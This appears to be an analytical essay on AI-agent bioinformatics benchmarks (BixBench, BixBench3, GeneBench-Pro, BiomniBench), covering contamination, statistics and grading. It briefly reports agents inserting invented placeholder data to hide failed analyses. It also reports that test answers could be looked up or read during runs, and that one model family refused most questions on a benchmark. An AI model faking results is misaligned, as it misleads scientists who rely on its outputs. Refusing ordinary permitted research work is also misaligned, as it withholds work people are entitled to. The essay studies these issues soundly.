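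Some of the gain from skill files may come from exposure to the benchmark. The DeepAutonomy Team used its audit of BixBench to write Bioinfoysis's skill files. The team turned recurring problems into general advice, such as checking the direction of a comparison, and kept "compatibility notes" for old BixBench questions that need unusual conventions. It calls the skills "benchmark-informed" rather than "benchmark-memorizing".

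The team's own numbers give some reason for doubt. The team modified 67 of the 205 questions and left 138 alone. Bioinfoysis got 169 right. If the team graded that run against the original answers, as it seems to have done, the agent must have matched at least 31 of the original answers to questions that the team later modified. Many of the faults in those questions may have been harmless, and the skills may also have taught the agent which convention each question expected. With GPT-5.5, Bioinfoysis got 46 of the 67 modified questions right, but the team does not give GPT-5.5's score on the old versions. Testing the same skills on capsules the team had never seen would be more informative.

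Models may also have been trained on the answers, which have been online since 2025. Phylo's dataset includes a canary string, a unique piece of text that helps developers find the files and keep them out of training data, but this works only if developers search for it. A more direct risk is that an agent could read the expert's finished notebook during a test, because Phylo's download includes it in the same archive as the data.

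GPT-5.5 had web access when it scored 98%, so it could in principle have looked up the answers. Its one mistake is weak evidence that it didn't, because a lookup would have corrected that mistake. Web access also helps legitimately, by providing outside resources that the offline models lacked. Nobody seems to have measured how much exposure to the answers, in training or during a test, has raised BixBench scores.

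If OpenAI used Phylo's set of 50 questions, the corrections to those questions would explain much of the jump. GPT-Rosalind's score of 75.1% suggests that OpenAI used the set of 205 instead, because four runs on 50 questions cannot produce that score. However, OpenAI may not have tested both models the same way.

The grader's effect on scores is also unknown, because nobody seems to have graded the same answers under two sets of rules. In K-Dense's results, for example, the agent answered 5.831 where the reference was 5.81, and failed an exact text match. The two analyses did differ slightly, since 5.831 rounds to 5.83, though K-Dense describes the mismatch as a formatting or precision problem. A grader that allowed a 1% difference would have raised K-Dense's score from 90% to 92%.

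### How much could be chance

A score on 50 questions is an estimate of how the agent would do on many similar ones. A 95% confidence interval gives a range that would contain the true rate in about 95 of 100 such tests. The simplest formula breaks down near 100%, and for 49 out of 50 it gives an upper limit of 102%. The Wilson interval avoids this. For a proportion *p* of *n* questions, with *z* = 1.96:

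- centre = (*p* + *z*²/2*n*) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)
- margin = *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 49 out of 50, the centre is 0.9458 and the margin is 0.0507, so the interval runs from 89.5% to 99.6%. For GPT-5.4's 44 out of 50, the interval runs from about 76% to 94%. That range includes the 78.5% that Navarro and colleagues measured for the same model, so the two harnesses may be equally good on this kind of question.

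GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 answered the same 50 questions in the April preprint, so it is better to compare them on the questions where they differed. GPT-5.4 missed six and GPT-5.5 missed one. If both missed that one, they differed on five questions, all in GPT-5.5's favour. If the two agents were equally good, all five would favour the same agent one time in 16. This is suggestive but falls short of the usual standard of one in 20.

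These calculations treat every question as independent, but questions on the same capsule are not. A common correction divides the number of questions by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the average number of questions per capsule and *r* is how strongly results within a capsule are correlated, from 0 to 1. With 205 questions on 54 capsules, *m* is 3.8. If *r* were 0.5 (an invented value), the 205 questions would give as much information as about 85 independent ones. The interval around Bioinfoysis's 82.4% would widen from 77–87% to 73–89%, and its lead of 1.9 points over OpenAI's figure for GPT-5.5 would be very weak evidence that it performs better.

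Averaging repeated runs reduces the effect of an agent's luck from one attempt to the next, but a score on the verified set still depends on the same 50 questions and 33 capsules. Phylo probably averaged three runs, since its four scores on that set all fit three runs of 50 questions (88.7% is 133 out of 150).

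## What a high score shows about research ability

When FutureHouse announced BixBench in March 2025, Rodriques and colleagues wrote that saturation "would signify a major breakthrough in AI development for scientific research". Thirteen months later, GPT-5.5 missed one of the 50 questions in a subset that Phylo had checked, and OpenAI has since called BixBench mostly saturated. The best score on the revised set, 82.4%, may be close to the highest achievable, because auditors dispute some of the reference answers.

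Nobody defined "breakthrough", so the prediction is hard to judge. The researchers also drew a more specific conclusion from the 17% score, which was that fully autonomous bioinformatics research was still out of reach. This was reasonable, since an agent that can't answer a defined question about a dataset can't run a study. But a high score doesn't prove the opposite, because research takes several abilities:

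- Answering a defined question from prepared data. Somebody else has chosen the question and collected files that contain the answer.
- Choosing an analysis when the data mislead. The obvious method gives a wrong result, and the analyst has to notice and change course.
- Carrying a long pipeline through from raw data. Each step uses the output of the one before, and the whole job may take many hours.
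- Deciding what to study.

BixBench measures how well an agent answers defined questions from prepared data. The questions leave some choices of method open, but agents get credit for making the same choice as the expert, and some of the highest-scoring agents had skill files that explained common conventions. The analyses are also small, with about 5.9 GB of data across all capsules, compared with an average of 67 GB per task in BixBench3.

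### BixBench3: redoing whole studies

For BixBench3, Koch and colleagues asked agents to redo the analyses in 20 published studies from the raw data, which range from 7 to 241 GB per study. The agent must produce 4 to 14 output files for each study, such as a table of gene counts or a list of affected pathways, for a total of 138. Sixteen of the studies measure gene activity, so the benchmark covers other kinds of biological data much less.

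One task uses a study of worms that lack the gene TCER-1. The agent receives sequencing data from normal worms and two mutant strains and must produce 14 files. The instructions name the program for each main step, often with its version number, and give the thresholds. For example, a gene counts as changed if its activity at least doubles or halves and its corrected p-value is below 0.05. An instruction like this would have made clear which genes to count in the earlier gene-count example.

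Each agent had a machine with 32 processors and 128 GB of memory, and up to 24 hours per task. It could install software and download reference genomes. A language model reviewed its other web requests and blocked any that could reveal the answers, such as a request for the original paper. Four of the studies date from 2021 to 2024, so some models may have been trained on them, but a table with thousands of values is much harder to recall than a single number.

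The grader compares each output with the published version, using measures that run from 0 to 1. For rows and columns, it uses the F1 score, which is twice the number of shared items divided by the total number of items in both lists. If a study reports 100 genes and the agent reports 110, of which 95 match, the score is 2 × 95 / 210 = 0.90. For numerical values, it uses Lin's concordance correlation coefficient, which penalises differences in scale as well as scatter. If the published values are 1, 2 and 3 and the agent reports 2, 4 and 6, the ordinary correlation is 1 but the concordance is 0.36. The grader also uses versions of F1 to check category labels, such as cell types, and positions in the genome.

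The grader then multiplies the measures that apply to the output, which passes if the product is at least 0.80:

| Output | Rows | Columns | Values | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.84 | Pass |
| B | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.79 | Fail |

Output B fails even though all three of its measures are at least 0.90, because several small discrepancies add up. If the three measures were equal, each would have to reach 0.93 for the output to pass.

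Koch and colleagues based the passing threshold on experts' ratings of 25 outputs from 1 to 5. A rating of 4 meant that differences from the published version did not change its main interpretation. Outputs rated 4 or 5 had an average score of 0.80, which became the threshold. This is strict, because some of those outputs must have scored below the average unless they all scored exactly 0.80. All 25 outputs came from one model, GLM 5.2, which is weak evidence for a threshold that applies to every model and study.

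A task's score is the share of its outputs that pass, and a model's score is the average over the 20 tasks. An output in a task with four outputs therefore counts 3.5 times as much as one in a task with 14.

### What BixBench3 found

In August 2026, the 13 models' scores ranged from 0.00 (Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) to 0.48 (GPT-5.6 Sol). The average attempt took 6.8 hours and cost $43, and the most expensive cost $525. Models that cost more did not reliably score higher. Gemini 3.1 Pro cost $129 per task and scored 0.25, while Kimi K3 cost $15 and scored 0.47. Each model attempted each task only once, so the scores partly reflect chance.

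Edison has added seven models since then. On the leaderboard from Koch and colleagues, Gemini 4 Argon leads with 0.523, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 0.515, Claude Opus 5.5 with 0.502 and GPT-6 Astra with 0.492. (Fable's entry is marked "with fallback", which probably means another model took over when Fable refused a request.) The top score has risen by 0.043, or less than one extra task in 20. Costs have fallen more clearly among the cheaper models. GPT-6 Luna scored 0.369 for $1.18 per task, while the older GPT-5.4 mini scored 0.364 for $8.47.

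The August models did much worse on the largest datasets. They averaged 0.10 on tasks with more than 100 GB of raw data, against 0.34 on tasks with 50 to 100 GB and 0.37 on smaller ones. Large files use up more of the 24 hours and of the machine's 500 GB disk. But the published averages imply that only about three tasks were that large, so those studies may also have been difficult in other ways.

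The number of steps had a less regular effect. Outputs one step from the raw data passed 30% of the time, those two steps away 44%, and those three or more steps away 24%. In their announcement, Koch and colleagues describe a general decline from 30% to 24%, but this leaves out the two-step outputs, which did best. Many one-step outputs are large tables of numbers, where small differences in processing can lower the score. The same differences may barely change a list of significant genes calculated from the table, which could explain why two-step outputs did better.

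*OmicsBench* (2026) provides clearer evidence that agents do worse on long analyses. It divides 97 study-sized tasks into 662 subtasks and gives them to the agent one after another. All 12 models scored lower after the first subtask, and lower on subtasks that built on their own earlier answers. Their most common mistake was selecting results by their own criterion instead of the one in the instructions.

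Koch and colleagues used a language model to label what went wrong in each BixBench3 run. Runs in the lowest-scoring quarter were twice as likely as runs overall to stop before finishing, and 2.2 times as likely to keep repeating a failing command. They also had more installation problems, missing samples and placeholder data (invented or empty values that the agent put in a file instead of real results, sometimes to hide a failed analysis). The labelling model had access to the grades, which may partly explain why it found more faults in low-scoring runs.

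The grader detects placeholder data because invented values don't match the published ones. A scientist with a new dataset has no published values to compare against and would have to check the agent's work some other way. If the scientist can't tell which outputs are correct, an agent that gets half of them right is much less useful.

Some low scores had little to do with biology. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.41, largely because it broke formatting rules in three tasks, for example by changing column names. Without those tasks, it scored 0.455 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.458.

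Koch and colleagues acknowledge that BixBench3 tests whether an agent can carry out a plan but not whether it can choose one. They also note that any errors in the original studies carry over into the reference outputs.

### GeneBench-Pro: choosing the analysis

*GeneBench-Pro*, by Li and Ho of OpenAI (2026), tests the judgement that BixBench3 leaves out. Each of its 129 problems gives an agent messy data and a quantity to estimate, but no method. The problems have 3 to 13 decision points, with a median of 6, and a plausible wrong choice at any of them leads to a different answer.

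The data are simulated, so Li and Ho know what produced them and can check that the right answer is recoverable. With real data, valid disagreements add up over a long analysis. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance at each of six steps of making a defensible choice that the question's author did not consider. Even if it never made a mistake, it would pass only 53% of the time (0.9⁶).

One problem is about screening for a recessive disease, which a child can inherit only if both parents carry a faulty copy of the gene. One parent has tested negative, and the other comes from a list of potential partners. The child's risk is one in four if both parents are carriers, so the agent needs to multiply 0.25 by the chance that someone who tested negative is still a carrier (0.0396) and by the share of carriers on the list (0.28). The right answer is 0.00277.

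The formula is simple, but the data are easy to misinterpret in several ways. The question concerns people of African ancestry, in whom the test is worse at detecting one kind of mutation, so using the average detection rate for everyone gives the wrong risk. Some signals look like that mutation but come from a similar stretch of DNA. Only some of the partners have test results, but the question asks about all the partners on the list. If 20% of the tested partners were carriers (an invented figure), an agent that ignored the untested partners would answer 0.00198, which is 29% too low.

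Li and Ho found that models often noticed a warning sign but did not change their analysis to deal with it. In one problem about drug response, a patient's condition affected when treatment started, and the treatment then affected the condition. GPT-5.5 used a standard survival model that could not handle this two-way effect. GPT-5.6 Sol excluded 818 patients flagged as existing users of the drug and reweighted the rest to account for why they started treatment. Lex Flagel of the company Gencove, who reviewed some of the problems, thought most agents failed because they weren't cautious enough about irregularities in the data.

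In June 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 28.7% of the time at its highest reasoning setting and 3.7% with reasoning turned off. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* later reported scores of 37.1% for GPT-6 Astra and 32.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark or the test set-up may have changed between the two reports, so Astra's score is better compared with 32.3% than with 28.7%. OpenAI left out Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 because they refused most of the questions.

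If every problem had six independent and equally hard decisions, a pass rate of 37.1% would mean getting each decision right about 85% of the time. But the problems vary a lot in difficulty. In the June test, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at 46% of the problems and solved 30% of them in at least half its attempts. At the time, OpenAI thought the benchmark might be saturated by the end of 2026, but Astra's score makes that look unlikely.

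The table compares models with scores on more than one of these tests. Both BixBench scores come from OpenAI, and the Gemini 3.1 Pro score appears in The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research*.

| Model | BixBench | BixBench3 | GeneBench-Pro (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 48.0% | 28.7% |
| GLM 5.2 | – | 46.3% | 4.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 46.0% | 16.0% |
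| GPT-5.5 | 80.5% | 43.1% | 12.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.0% | 24.8% | 3.1% |

GPT-5.5 answered four-fifths of the BixBench questions correctly but passed 12% of the time on GeneBench-Pro. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.2 scored within two points of each other on BixBench3, where the instructions supply the method, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored six times as high as GLM 5.2 on GeneBench-Pro. Bioinfoysis, an agent that uses Kimi K2.6, scored 82.4% on BixBench, while Kimi K2.6 without that agent's harness scored 4.4% on GeneBench-Pro. Carrying out a plan and choosing one therefore seem to be fairly separate abilities, and a high BixBench score is weak evidence of the ability to choose a plan.

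OpenAI's models lead on a benchmark that OpenAI built, so their lead calls for some caution. However, the company used its own models to make the problems harder and expected this to put them at a disadvantage. It has also given 50 unpublished problems to Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, so an outside check is possible. Reviewers estimated that a typical problem would take an expert 20 to 40 hours, but nobody seems to have timed experts or measured how often they get the answer right.

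OpenAI's safety reports treat computational biology mainly as a useful skill. The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists genomics and quantitative biology under "beneficial capability evaluations", separate from the tests for biological and chemical risk. The June report on GPT-Rosalind-5.5 similarly lists quantitative biology among the areas OpenAI tested with industry experts, and covers the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's process for assessing dangerous capabilities, separately.

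### Scoring the analysis as well as the answer

BixBench, BixBench3 and GeneBench-Pro all grade results. Phylo argues that this wastes information, because a score of zero does not show where an analysis went wrong. An agent can also reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Phylo compares its alternative to peer review, in which reviewers examine the methods because repeating the experiments would be slow and expensive.

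Phylo's own benchmark, *BiomniBench*, scores the record of the agent's work against a rubric, a list of criteria written for each task with the help of an expert or one of the original study's authors. The criteria cover how the agent handled the data, chose its methods, applied statistics, used sources and reasoned about the biology. Phylo's preliminary comparison with human scientists, on 15 tasks, gave these scores:

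| Agent or group | Score |
|---|---|
| Senior pharmaceutical scientists | 68.5 |
| Biomni Lab | 65.0 |
| Edison Analysis | 52.7 |
| OpenAI Agents SDK with GPT-5.2 | 51.4 |
| Junior scientists | 48.5 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 47.8 |

The human groups make these scores easier to interpret than BixBench's. Three of the four agents scored within about four points of the junior scientists. But there were only 15 tasks, Phylo doesn't say how many scientists took part, and its own agent again scored highest.

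Senior scientists with at least five years' experience in large pharmaceutical companies lost almost a third of the points, which is also puzzling. Either they made many mistakes or the rubric rewards things that competent scientists reasonably leave out. One criterion rewards citing peer-reviewed literature, which a language model can do easily and a busy scientist may skip. If the five areas had equal weight, an agent with 95 for sources and 50 in each other area would score 59, and a scientist with 40 for sources and 65 in each other area would score 60. Their totals would be almost the same, although the scientist is clearly the better analyst.

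In the full 100-task version, agents reliably used real sources but fell short on choosing methods and interpreting the biology. The scores for each area are therefore more informative than the total.

A rubric still relies on one expert's choices, since an expert has to decide which methods deserve points. *BIABench* (2026), a benchmark for analysing microscope images, points out that a language model produces the whole *BiomniBench* score. BIABench instead ranks agents by measurements it can calculate against known answers. It reports a language model's score for the process separately, along with how well that score agrees with human judgement. This seems better because a persuasive write-up cannot improve an agent's rank.

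### Deciding what to study

None of these benchmarks tests whether an agent can find a question worth asking, so the evidence on that comes from individual projects. Koch and colleagues cite Robin, a system that proposed a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease, over repeated rounds of laboratory work. They also credit Kosmos, which Edison is developing, with seven discoveries, three of which reproduced findings that other researchers had not yet published or had released only as preprints.

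The three reproduced findings are good evidence that Kosmos can reach correct results, because other scientists had reached them independently. They are weaker evidence that it can choose a research direction, since people had already thought those questions worth pursuing. A list of discoveries also leaves out the ideas that produced no findings, and it doesn't separate the system's choices from those of the people running it. A proper test would be to have an agent and a group of scientists each propose studies from the same starting data, and then to carry out both sets, which would take far longer than grading a gene count.
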